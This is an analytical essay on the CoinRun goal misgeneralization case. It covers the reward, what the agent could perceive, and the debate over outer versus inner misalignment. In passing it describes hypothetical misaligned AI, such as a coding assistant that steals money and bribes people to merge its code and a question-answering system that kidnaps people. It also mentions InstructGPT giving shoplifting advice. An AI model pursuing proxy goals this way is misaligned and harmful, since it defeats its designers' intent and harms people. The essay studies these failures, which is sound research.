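# The CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level: whether its reward was correct and whether it could see the coin

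## The game, the trained agent and the two questions

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game, like *Sonic the Hedgehog* but much simpler. OpenAI built it to measure how well a trained AI system copes with levels it was not trained on. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game and then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

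The case has since become a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The usual account is that the training reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin, and that the agent could get the coin but had learned to run to the end of the level instead. Both claims are open to question, and testing them requires understanding the game and how the agent learned to play it.

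### The game and its two versions

Before CoinRun, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorizing them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to distinguish memorization from the ability to play new levels. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, so researchers have a practically unlimited supply and can keep some levels back for testing. The program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which governs how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

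The character always starts at the far left, and the single coin is always at the far right. The space between them contains stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, crates, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Running into a hazard kills the character immediately. A level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An average attempt lasts about 100 steps, according to OpenAI's announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. Only touching the coin earns a reward.

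At each time step the agent receives a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, not a list of objects or their coordinates. The picture stays centred on the character as it moves and covers only part of the level, so in an ordinary level the coin usually comes into view only as the character nears the end. Until then the agent has to keep moving right with no coin in the picture.

The game exists in two versions. An agent needs to know whether the character is rising or falling to time its jumps, but it cannot tell from a single still picture. In the original version, Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares into the top left corner of the picture, one for horizontal and one for vertical velocity. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues later made a slightly changed CoinRun the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection they described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement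 Learning* (2019). The Procgen version leaves out the squares, which they say makes the game significantly harder.

The difference matters for comparing results. In 2021, Koch and colleagues trained their agent on the Procgen version and used the same version to build their moved-coin levels, test levels in which the coin lies at a random reachable spot. The most detailed study of what happens inside a CoinRun network, published the year before, used the original version. When Koch and colleagues ran that older network on their moved-coin levels, the pictures lacked the velocity squares it had been trained with. An unusual response could come from the coin's new position, the missing squares, or both.

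### How the agent learned

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody programs the game's goal into the agent. The CoinRun agent is a neural network with two outputs, the policy (or actor) and the value function (or critic).

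For each picture, the policy assigns a probability to every available action, such as moving right or jumping, and the program draws one action according to those probabilities.

The value function predicts future reward. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a discount factor γ, which Koch and colleagues set at 0.999 per time step. If r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next and so on, the value of a situation s is the expected sum

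V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

CoinRun has only one reward, and collecting it ends the level, so nearly all of these terms are zero. The prediction is in effect the probability that the agent will get the coin, discounted for the time it will take. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps counts for about 90% of its full reward, and one 500 steps away for about 61%. In an ordinary level the coin is at the end, so the prediction should rise in the same way as the character approaches either the coin or the end of the level.

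Koch and colleagues used a common training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO lets the agent play for a while, then compares the rewards that followed each action with what the value function had predicted. It makes an action more likely in similar situations if the result was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse. To keep learning stable, PPO removes the incentive for large policy changes in a single update.

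PPO uses the value function during training as a standard of comparison, but the policy does not use it to choose actions. The value function could in principle respond to a coin while the policy did not, or the reverse, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. PPO trains the network only on a record of pictures, actions and the rewards that the agent actually collects. It has no access to the rule in the game's code that gives a reward for touching the coin.

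### The training set-up

Koch and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, using the harder of Procgen's two difficulty settings. A training run took about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor. In every training level, the coin was in its usual place at the right-hand end.

The number of training levels matters because agents trained on few levels tend to memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues tested this in the original game. When the better of the two network designs they compared in full was trained on 100 levels, it completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. When it was trained on 16,000 levels, it completed about 98% of both. On the Procgen games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. An agent trained on 100,000 levels should be well past that point, so it should also be able to jump over saws and chasms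 in new levels.

In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy on blanked-out pictures to find the score that is trivially achievable. On CoinRun it scored 5 out of a possible 10. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the policy reached it about half the time with no information about the level, presumably by moving right and jumping. A network can therefore earn substantial reward by heading right before it has learned to recognize anything. A fully trained agent still has to use the picture to earn the rest of the score, which depends on dealing with obstacles.

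The network uses a convolutional design called IMPALA. It applies the same small filters across the whole picture in successive layers, so that early layers respond to simple patterns of colour and later ones can respond to whole objects. The policy and the value function are two smaller networks on top of this shared part. If the shared part detects coins, that information is available to both, but one or both may not use it.

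Koch and colleagues left out the memory components of the original IMPALA design and gave the network one picture at a time rather than a short sequence, so each action depends only on the current picture. Once a coin has scrolled out of view, the agent has no record of it and can turn back for it only by chance. Any test of whether the agent responds to a coin therefore has to examine moments when the coin is in the picture.

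### The finding and its two names

On levels where the coin had been moved, the agent sometimes ran into it by accident but often missed it and went on to the end of the level. It handled obstacles along the way competently. Koch and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to reach the far right end rather than to go after the coin, and called this an "objective robustness failure". They contrasted it with a capability failure, in which a system can no longer do what the task requires in the new situation.

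The work began as a project of the 2021 AI Safety Camp, whose organizers brought the team together. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented it on the online forum LessWrong on 23 June of that year, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Jack Koch's user name). Other writers had already distinguished between an agent that loses a skill and one that keeps the skill but pursues the wrong objective. As far as the team knew, they were the first to demonstrate this distinction explicitly in trained agents. CoinRun was one of several examples, and the others used mazes.

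A revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year later and gave the failure its lasting name. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The conference slides compare this with a capability failure, also in CoinRun, in which changing the contrast of the pictures corrupts the agent's input. When only the coin is moved, the rest of the picture stays much as it was in training, and the agent still reaches the end of the level.

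### Was the reward correct?

A reward is misspecified if it reinforces behaviour its designers did not want. Koch and colleagues use the agent's score to distinguish misspecification from their own finding. Under a misspecified reward, an agent scores highly while behaving in an unintended way. Their agent scored poorly on the moved-coin levels because it missed the coin, which was the only source of reward. By this standard, the reward was not misspecified.

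The agent never trained on levels where the coin had been moved. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so a reward for reaching the end would have given the agent the same feedback as the reward for getting the coin. One can then say that the coin reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. One can also say that the feedback was underspecified, meaning that it was correct wherever the agent received it but fitted more than one goal.

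The lesson of CoinRun depends on which description is right. If the reward was faulty, this is a case of misspecification, a problem researchers already knew well before 2021, and the lesson is to write better rewards. If the reward was correct, stating the designers' goal more carefully would not have helped, and the remedy has to be a change in the training levels or in how the network generalizes. If the goal was underspecified, the training levels are again the place to look for a remedy, but the claim that the agent got something wrong is weaker, because nothing in its training favoured the coin over the end of the level.

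### Could the agent see the coin?

The agent's skill with saws, enemies and chasms is evidence that its network detects them, but not that it detects a coin in the middle of a level. During training, every coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, close to the wall there. A network that responded only to the wall, or to a coin only when it was near the wall, would have earned just as much reward.

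"Seeing" the coin can also mean different things. The coin's pixels may be present in the picture, which depends on how the game draws it. The network's internal activity may change when a coin is there, which researchers can examine directly. That change may or may not affect the policy. An agent that runs past a visible coin may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it without changing its actions, and a video of the agent looks the same in both cases.

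If the network cannot recognize a moved coin, the behaviour is much weaker evidence about the agent's goal. The agent might have a narrow capability failure that affects recognizing coins but not jumping or dodging. Koch and colleagues recorded a failure of capability when the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective when it missed the coin and reached the end. They would therefore have recorded a failure of objective for an agent that could run to the end but could not recognize the coin.

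Koch and colleagues think the distinction matters because an incompetent system can at worst cause accidents, whereas a competent system with the wrong objective can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results. They say a system has an objective if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents the objective internally. The description "it runs to the end of the level" predicts this agent's behaviour well, even if the network never detects a coin that has been moved. Whether that is enough to rule out a capability failure depends on whether recognizing the coin counts as a capability.

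## What the reward paid for

A reward that looks right in a one-line description can still include a term that trains the agent toward something else, such as a few points for progress through the level. If CoinRun's reward had included such a term, the agent's run to the end would be an ordinary case of reward misspecification. We therefore first need to establish exactly what the game rewarded and when.

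### The payment and the end of a run

Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and all other rewards are 0, according to Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues. Death ends the run (one attempt at one level) but has no penalty beyond the lost chance to reach the coin. A character that falls into lava at step 30 therefore gets the same reward of 0 as one that stands still until the 1,000-step limit.

Several other Procgen games do reward smaller achievements along the way. In Climber, for instance, Cobbe and colleagues gave the player a small reward for each star and a larger one for collecting them all.

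Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the moved-coin experiment in their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, and they give the reward for the coin as 1 instead of 10. The difference does not change the goal, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of all possible behaviours unchanged.

### Possible hidden flaws

No published description of CoinRun mentions a reward for moving right. Training still makes the agent more likely to move right, because that is the way to the coin in an ordinary level. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which rewards collecting coins too. Its coins are scattered across platforms, so the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps and could not collect them all by running to one side of the level.

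Cobbe and colleagues chose a discount of 0.999 per step for the original game because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. This discount gives the agent only a slight incentive to hurry. Finishing 10 steps sooner raises the value of the coin by about 1%, so a risky shortcut is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of survival by less than that. A coin at step 80 is worth about 9.23, which is more than the same coin further away, so the discount can't explain why an agent would run past a coin halfway through a level.

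Reward normalization rescales rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues used it, as Cobbe and colleagues had for Procgen, but they do not give the formula. The common method divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, so a reward of zero stays zero and the reward for the coin stays positive. A method that also subtracted an average would turn each zero into a small penalty and give the agent more reason to hurry. Neither method would favour the end of the level over the coin, because normalization uses only the rewards, and these are the same in training whether the game rewards reaching the coin or reaching the end.

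PPO as used here also adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. This small term is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the available actions, and it is meant to keep the agent trying different things. Training therefore favours something besides the coin, but the bonus depends only on the policy's probabilities, so it does not favour reaching the end of the level over reaching the coin.

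**The step limit and impossible levels.** The limit of 1,000 steps is twice what an optimal agent needs on the longest levels, so it should rarely cut off a competent run. Some levels may be impossible to finish, although Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable. The game's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists known faults in four other games. In Jumper, for example, the player starts on top of an enemy or the goal in about 7% of levels, so the level ends after one action. The documentation lists no faults for CoinRun, which is mildly reassuring, though a subtle one could have gone unnoticed.

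Rewarding the agent for reaching the end wall when no coin is there, or even ending the run at that point, would be the most serious flaw, because it would make the end of the level matter apart from the coin. The documentation does describe an episode as ending when the player reaches the end of a level, but that sentence covers all 16 games and loosely refers to completing a level.

A replication provides a more direct check. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) modified CoinRun so that they could place the coin anywhere, and trained an agent on levels with the coin in its usual position. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the end of the level. They report on the *Goal Misgeneralization* website that the run continued there until time ran out and gave no reward. They describe the same outcome on *coinrun videos*, a page of randomly selected recordings,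 so the description does not rest only on hand-picked examples. Armstrong and colleagues also show an agent that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, which could not happen if touching the wall ended the run.

These checks show no reward for anything other than the coin. The explanation for the agent's behaviour must therefore be what the coin reward had in common with other possible rewards during training.

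### Two rules with the same training record

Suppose that the character touches the coin at step T. Under the coin reward, the agent receives 10 at step T and 0 at every other step. Under the end reward, it receives 10 when it first reaches the end of the level and 0 at every other step. In an ordinary level the coin is at the end, so both payments come at step T. The return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards in the run, is then

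G = 10γᵀ

under either rule. For a coin touched at step 200, this is 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.19. If the character dies or runs out of time before reaching the coin, the return is 0 under either rule. The two rules give different returns only when the coin is somewhere else:

| Run | Return under the coin reward | Return under the end reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level, coin touched at the end at step 200 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
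| Ordinary level, character dies at step 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved-coin level, coin touched at step 80 | 9.23 | 0 |
| Moved-coin level, coin missed and end reached at step 200 | 0 | 8.19 |

Training contained only runs like those in the first two rows. In those runs, every reward is the same under each rule, and so is the total.

The choice of rule therefore could not have affected the agent. If two training processes started from the same network and used the same levels and random numbers, one with the coin reward and the other with the end reward, both agents would take the same first action. Because Procgen games are deterministic, both would then receive the same next picture, and they would also receive the same reward. PPO would have identical records in both cases, so it would adjust the networks identically. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two processes would end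 with identical networks.

A better learning algorithm would not have helped if it had only these runs and rewards to learn from. A human player might guess that the coin is the goal from experience of other games, where coins are usually prizes, but the CoinRun network started without any such experience.

When several goals fit the training record equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network design and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in CoinRun if this bias does not match what the designers intended. They expect a learner to favour substitute goals that depend on simpler features of the picture or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They say the substitute goal in CoinRun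 appears easier to learn than the coin, but they do not measure the difficulty of each goal separately, so this comes closer to describing the result than explaining it.

They describe that substitute goal as "move right", which is slightly different from reaching the end. The training record rules out a reward for every step to the right, because the agent received nothing until it touched the coin. The agent could still have learned to move right, since an agent that does so and avoids obstacles collects the coin at the end of every ordinary level. PPO strengthens behaviour that earns reward, even when rewarding that behaviour directly would have produced different rewards.

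### How exact the match has to be

Armstrong and colleagues build this situation into their definition of goal misgeneralization. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward. Let E be the set of training levels and E′ the set of test levels. Write π for the agent's policy, πᴿ for a policy that earns as much as possible under R, and πᴿ′ for one that earns as much as possible under R′. The agent misgeneralizes if there is some R′ for which

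on E: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

on E′: π ≈ πᴿ′, but πᴿ′ is not close to πᴿ.

In CoinRun, R is the reward for reaching the coin and R′ is the reward for reaching the end of the level. On the training levels, an agent seeking the coin behaves the same way as one seeking the end, so the trained agent's behaviour is consistent with both. On the test levels, those two agents behave differently, and the trained agent behaves like the one seeking the end.

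The definition requires only that the best policies for the two rewards be approximately the same in training. Armstrong and colleagues go further and treat the rewards themselves as equal on the training levels, because they consider getting to the right obviously the same as getting the coin. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues call the two goals "perfectly correlated" in training. Neither team reports checking whether the character can reach the end wall without touching the coin.

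The agent might, for instance, jump over the coin and hit the wall above it. It would then see the character at the wall and get a reward of 0 for that step, and it would get the reward of 10 only when it touched the coin. Such a run would contain some evidence that the reward comes from touching the coin.

The evidence would probably be weak. Because the coin is next to the wall, a character that jumped over the coin would normally fall onto it within a few steps. If the character hit the wall at step 200 and touched the coin at step 210, the coin reward would give a return of about 8.11, and a reward for touching the wall would give about 8.19. PPO would have to detect this 1% difference among the much larger differences between runs that succeed and runs that end in death.

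The evidence would be stronger if the character could stay at the wall until time ran out, for example on a ledge above the coin. That run would score 0 under the coin reward and about 8.19 under the wall reward. Such runs must be rare for a well-trained agent, at least in the original game, where the better network design failed about 2% of the time, including deaths on the way. They could have been more common early in training, but an unskilled agent also reaches the end less often.

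Even if the agent often jumped over the coin, some reward rules would be impossible to tell apart. "The end of the level" could mean the wall or the exact spot beside it where the coin lies. Jumps over the coin could teach the agent that touching the wall is not enough, but not whether the reward is for the coin or for the spot. The coin is always at that spot in ordinary levels, so the two rules give the same reward however the character jumps.

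How often the character reached the end wall before the coin is an open question. The answer depends on what the agent did in the last few columns of a level during training and on the exact layout of those columns, which is fixed by the game code that Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues published as procgenAISC. Anyone who retrains the agent could settle the question by logging each time the character touches the wall before the coin.

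## Whether a reward can be correct where training never tests it

Training on ordinary levels would have produced effectively the same agent whether the reward was for getting the coin or for reaching the end. Anyone who calls the coin reward correct must therefore have a reason other than its effect on training. They may mean that the rule would still reward the right thing on levels where the coin has been moved, or only that none of the feedback the agent received was wrong. Others reply that a reward can only be judged together with the training levels, and that the CoinRun reward was inadequate for the levels used.

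Researchers often discuss this in terms of outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment is a fault in the training objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and what the trained system pursues. Most writers count reward misspecification as outer and goal misgeneralization as inner.

### The rule as written

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues treat the reward as a function R that assigns a number to every valid combination of a situation, an action and the next situation, including situations that never came up in training. R therefore assigns the usual 10 to touching a coin halfway through a level. On this view the reward was correct because the program would still have rewarded the right thing after the coin moved.

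Their definition of goal misgeneralization has two parts. The agent must earn little reward on the test levels, and its behaviour there must look goal-directed. To make the second part precise, they compare two explanations of a run τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Behaviour looks goal-directed if, on average, the run is more probable under an agent pursuing some objective R than under a fixed policy d that pursues nothing. The first probability is averaged over possible objectives with prior weights η(R), and the second is averaged over such policies. The team calculated both only for a small grid world, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, the judgement that the agent is goal-directed is based on watching it play. The written reward rule matters only to the other part of the definition, which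 is that the agent's score is low.

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, starts from the same test. If a system behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment, the failure is outer if the behaviour would score highly on the original reward function, and inner if it would score poorly. He warns that the test becomes unclear when the new environment is very different from the training one, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward to it. CoinRun mostly avoids this difficulty, since only the coin's position changed.

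Ngo then points out that people usually want to know what caused the misbehaviour, and that an agent that does no learning on the test levels can't have learned from the rewards there. Its behaviour depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalizes from them. In CoinRun, no training run included the 10 points for a coin halfway through a level, so those points can't have shaped the network.

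This seems decisive if the written rule is supposed to explain the agent's behaviour. The rule can still serve as a standard for judging the result, just as an examiner can accurately mark a question that the course never covered. But a poor result might reflect a gap in the training more than a fault in the agent.

### Correct feedback that fits two goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues judge the reward by the feedback that the agent actually received. They describe training as a search for parameters θ that make a function f score well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can score equally well on those data and behave differently afterwards. Which one the search finds depends on inductive bias and also on chance, for example through the network's random starting values. In CoinRun, θ₁ might produce an agent that goes for the coin and θ₂ one that runs to the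 end. On this view the feedback was correct but underspecified.

Their example is an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 if it does, 0 if not). It searches for weights that give Alice's chosen flights the highest scores. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3 respectively.

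In one training example, Alice chooses a non-stop night flight costing 7:

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with the learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights predict Alice's choice here and in the second training example. But the learned weights favour expensive night flights, so if the assistant later has to choose between two non-stop flights, it will take an expensive one at night over a cheap one by day. Alice's examples were all correct, but the only non-stop flight on offer had always been a night flight, just as the coin had always been at the end of the level.

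In some other standard examples of goal misgeneralization, the training record favors one goal over the other more clearly than it does in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When tested on episodes of 200 steps, the agent collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. As Shah and colleagues point out, the training record was enough to tell the two goals apart, because the agent received points for apples and never for shields.

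In another game, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

In both the shields game and the keys game, the agent had evidence that it did not use, while in CoinRun it had little or none. The phrase "the wrong goal from a correct reward" therefore fits those two games better than CoinRun, even though CoinRun is the better-known example.

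Shah and colleagues also use an earlier distinction between three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

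In CoinRun, the ideal objective is getting the coin, and the design objective is the coin reward. On levels where the coin has been moved, the revealed objective is reaching the end, so the gap is between the design objective and the agent's behaviour. On ordinary levels, the agent's behaviour fits both getting the coin and reaching the end. Shah and colleagues allow for this because they define a goal relative to a particular environment.

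### Why CoinRun is easier to classify than most cases

Comparing objectives requires knowing what the reward would have been in situations that never came up in training. CoinRun's reward is a program, so anyone can run it on a level where the coin has been moved and see what reward it gives. For a system trained on human judgements, there may be no clear answer about what the reward would have been.

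*Goal Misgeneralization* discusses one such system, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization, but OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with only some raters favouring them. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

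They also imagine a coding assistant that humans reward by merging its changes into a project. The assistant eventually steals money and bribes people to click "merge". If the design objective was useful code, the assistant learned the wrong goal. If the objective was the click, the assistant did what the designers had rewarded. The story leaves open which objective was intended, whereas CoinRun's code specifies what earns the 10 points.

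A second way to classify a failure is to ask only whether the training feedback was good. If it was, the fault lies in how the system generalized. This avoids guessing about untested situations, but it requires a standard for good feedback. CoinRun's feedback was good if the standard is rewarding good actions, because every rewarded run ended with the coin. It was inadequate if the actions must also be taken for the right reasons, because the agent received the same 10 points whether it was responding to the coin or to the wall behind it.

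No reward based only on the agent's actions could have met that stricter standard on ordinary levels. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards partly on a network's internal activity. He accepts that if these proposals worked, more failures would count as outer failures, because designers could then be at fault for not penalizing the wrong internal activity.

The remaining approach is to look for the root cause. Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure is outer. If the network had such a strong bias toward the misbehaviour that changing the rewards would hardly have helped, the failure is inner.

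Ngo's measure does not fit CoinRun well. Changing the rewards on ordinary levels could not have corrected the agent, because the coin is at the end of those levels, so any rule that rewards getting it also rewards reaching the end. The failure is therefore inner by Ngo's measure, but this is not evidence of a strong bias, since even a slight preference for the end would have gone uncorrected.

Ngo prefers to define a goal as a network's internal representation of some feature of outcomes, where the representation correlates strongly with the network's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. For a final goal, one valued for its own sake, the correlation remains after controlling for other features. Under this definition, an agent with no such representations has no goals and is neither aligned nor misaligned. The coin and the end wall appear together in ordinary levels, so nobody can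 separate their effects there. Finding out whether the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal in this sense therefore requires measuring the network when the coin has moved, because arguments about the reward can't settle the question.

### The training levels as part of the specification

John Wentworth argued in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that many supposedly inner failures are faults in what the designers specified. He treats the reward and the training environment as a single objective. If training worked perfectly, it would find the policy

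π* = argmax_π E[Σₜ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation is over the training environment. Now suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly. If the policy is optimal by this measure, the objective allowed the bad behaviour and the failure is outer. If it isn't optimal, the training algorithm failed to find something better.

On ordinary CoinRun levels, a policy that ignores the coin and runs to the end can do as well as any other. The real agent falls a little short of optimal because it sometimes dies, not because it ignores the coin. By Wentworth's argument, the designers did fail to specify the coin. His own example comes from evolution. Before birth control existed, wanting it did not reduce anyone's number of descendants, so natural selection did not act against that desire.

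One commenter objected that training can never match the world exactly, so under this definition practically every failure after training would be an outer one. Wentworth replied that the two need not be identical, as long as the training procedure handles the differences that matter. The objection is strongest when nobody could have foreseen the difference, and weaker in CoinRun, where the researchers could change the program that places the coin.

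Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction between outer and inner alignment, rejected the definition in the comments on Wentworth's post. He judges only the reward function. A reward is outer aligned if every policy that is optimal under it, given perfect training and unlimited data, behaves as people want. "Unlimited data" here includes the situations the system will meet after training. The end reward fails this test, but the coin reward passes if the data include moved-coin levels, because an optimal policy would then get the coin on those levels too.

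Wentworth answered that unlimited data do not settle the question, because the best policy can depend on how often each situation occurs. He gave the example of a medical scan that could come from a patient with cancer or one without, where the best prediction depends on how common each case is.

CoinRun is simpler. Suppose a share p of levels have a moved coin, and a policy of running to the end misses the coin on a share m of those. It then fails on an extra p × m of all levels compared with an equally skilled policy that always gets the coin. If 1% of levels have a moved coin and it misses half of those coins, it fails on an extra 0.5% of levels. This loss is small, but it means running to the end is not optimal when p and m are above zero. There is little trade-off between the two types of level, because the picture shows where the coin is once the character gets close. The two policies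 are equally good only when p is zero, as it was in training.

On Hubinger's view, the coin reward was therefore correct and the failure was in robustness. A commenter who had discussed the terms with him divided robustness into capability robustness and objective robustness, and reserved "inner alignment" for systems that themselves carry out optimization. By those definitions, CoinRun would be a failure of objective robustness, which is what Koch and colleagues first called it. It would be an inner alignment failure only if there were evidence that the network itself carries out optimization, and Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate this.

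Wentworth later added an update. He recognized that Hubinger and others were counting errors of generalization as inner failures by definition, and he restated his claim as

(outer alignment) + (no generalization error) + (full optimization) ⇒ alignment.

He found their definitions reasonable but the names misleading. When the claim is put this way, both sides can agree that training on CoinRun found a policy that was nearly optimal on ordinary levels but generalized badly. Their remaining disagreement is about whether to call the choice of levels a flaw in the specification, which is a question of wording.

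### Whose goal was it to get the coin?

All of these positions require a goal for judging the agent. Cobbe and colleagues, who built the game, described the task as collecting the coin at the end of the level. They wanted to know whether agents could handle new levels from the same generator, so they didn't need to decide whether the coin or the end of the level was essential. An agent that ran to the end and touched the coin there completed the task as they described it.

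The team that moved the coin had also trained the agent with the coin in its usual place. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues report that one of them, Lee Sharkey, conceived the CoinRun demonstration and that others modified the game. The team chose training levels that could not teach the agent to pursue the coin in order to demonstrate the failure. This is a legitimate experiment, but the coin was the "intended goal" because the experimenters assigned it that role, not because a designer had tried to communicate a wish and been misunderstood.

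When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they described the goal of the game as collecting the coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. They mentioned the coin's position separately, as a default setting. Their description makes clear that the position is not part of the goal, which the original description left open.

In describing one of their maze experiments, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that whether an agent's goal has misgeneralized depends on what the agent was meant to do. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. They call this goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems", but someone who wanted the agent to collect yellow objects would call the same behaviour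 a success.

The question is less open for CoinRun than for the maze. The program gives the reward for the coin wherever it lies, and the game is named after the coin. CoinRun-Platforms, the harder variant, also rewards collecting coins. But an ordinary level has only one coin, and touching it ends the level, so the coin could just as well mark the finish. A person who knows the code and the name would probably find the coin the more natural reading of the goal, but the agent had access to neither.

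*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a forum post, attributes much of the disagreement to tasks with a narrow scope. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. A reward for correct answers seems complete for the task of answering questions, but it doesn't penalize the kidnapping, which the designers certainly care about. The post proposes deciding explicitly which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

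Whether the CoinRun agent failed also depends on the scope of its task. If the task is to get the coin wherever it is, the agent fails when it misses the coin. If the task is only to complete levels like the original ones, with the coin at the end, then levels where the coin has been moved are outside the task, and the experiment shows what the agent learned, but not that it failed.

### Changing the rule without changing the agent

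Suppose that the designers want the coin but write the end reward by mistake. They train on ordinary levels and get the same agent as before. The different tests then give these labels:

| Basis for the label | Designers wrote the coin reward | Designers wrote the end reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score on moved-coin levels (Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues) | Goal misgeneralization | Reward misspecification |
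| Feedback given in training (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | Underspecification | Underspecification |
| Optimal policies with unlimited data (Hubinger) | Robustness failure | Outer misalignment |
| Reward and training levels together (Wentworth) | Outer misalignment | Outer misalignment |

Two of the four labels change although the agent does not. The comparison of ideal, design and revealed objectives would also give a different label, because the gap would now be between what the designers wanted and what they wrote. Shah and colleagues present this comparison alongside their point about underspecified feedback as if the two gave the same result. They do in the actual experiment, but not if the designers write the wrong rule.

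A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a similar example, in which an agent trains in mazes where every exit door is red and later meets doors of other colours. The commenter called it an outer failure if the reward was for reaching red objects, and an inner failure if the reward was for reaching the exit but the agent learned to seek red objects. The commenter added that training generally cannot produce an aligned agent after an outer failure. That does not hold if the two rewards agree throughout training, because an agent that seeks the exit is then equally likely to emerge under either reward.

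The usual remedy for misspecification is to correct the reward. Designers who had written the end reward could replace it with the coin reward, train again on the same levels and get the same agent. To change the agent, they would also have to move the coin in some of the training levels. Designers who had written the coin reward would only have to move the coin. Which reward they wrote had no effect on the original agent, but it matters to the remedy because it determines the feedback once the levels change. Ngo's third framing, for systems that keep learning in use, concerns how much of this further feedback it would take to change the agent's goal.

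Other remedies leave the levels unchanged. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests keeping several solutions that fit the training data and asking a human when they disagree. For CoinRun, this would help only if at least one of the solutions went for the coin. If the system required all of them to agree, it might also ask too often. Armstrong and colleagues claim that an agent with an underdefined goal can extend it correctly to new situations without receiving reward information there. But to check that an extension is correct, someone still has to say what the goal was.

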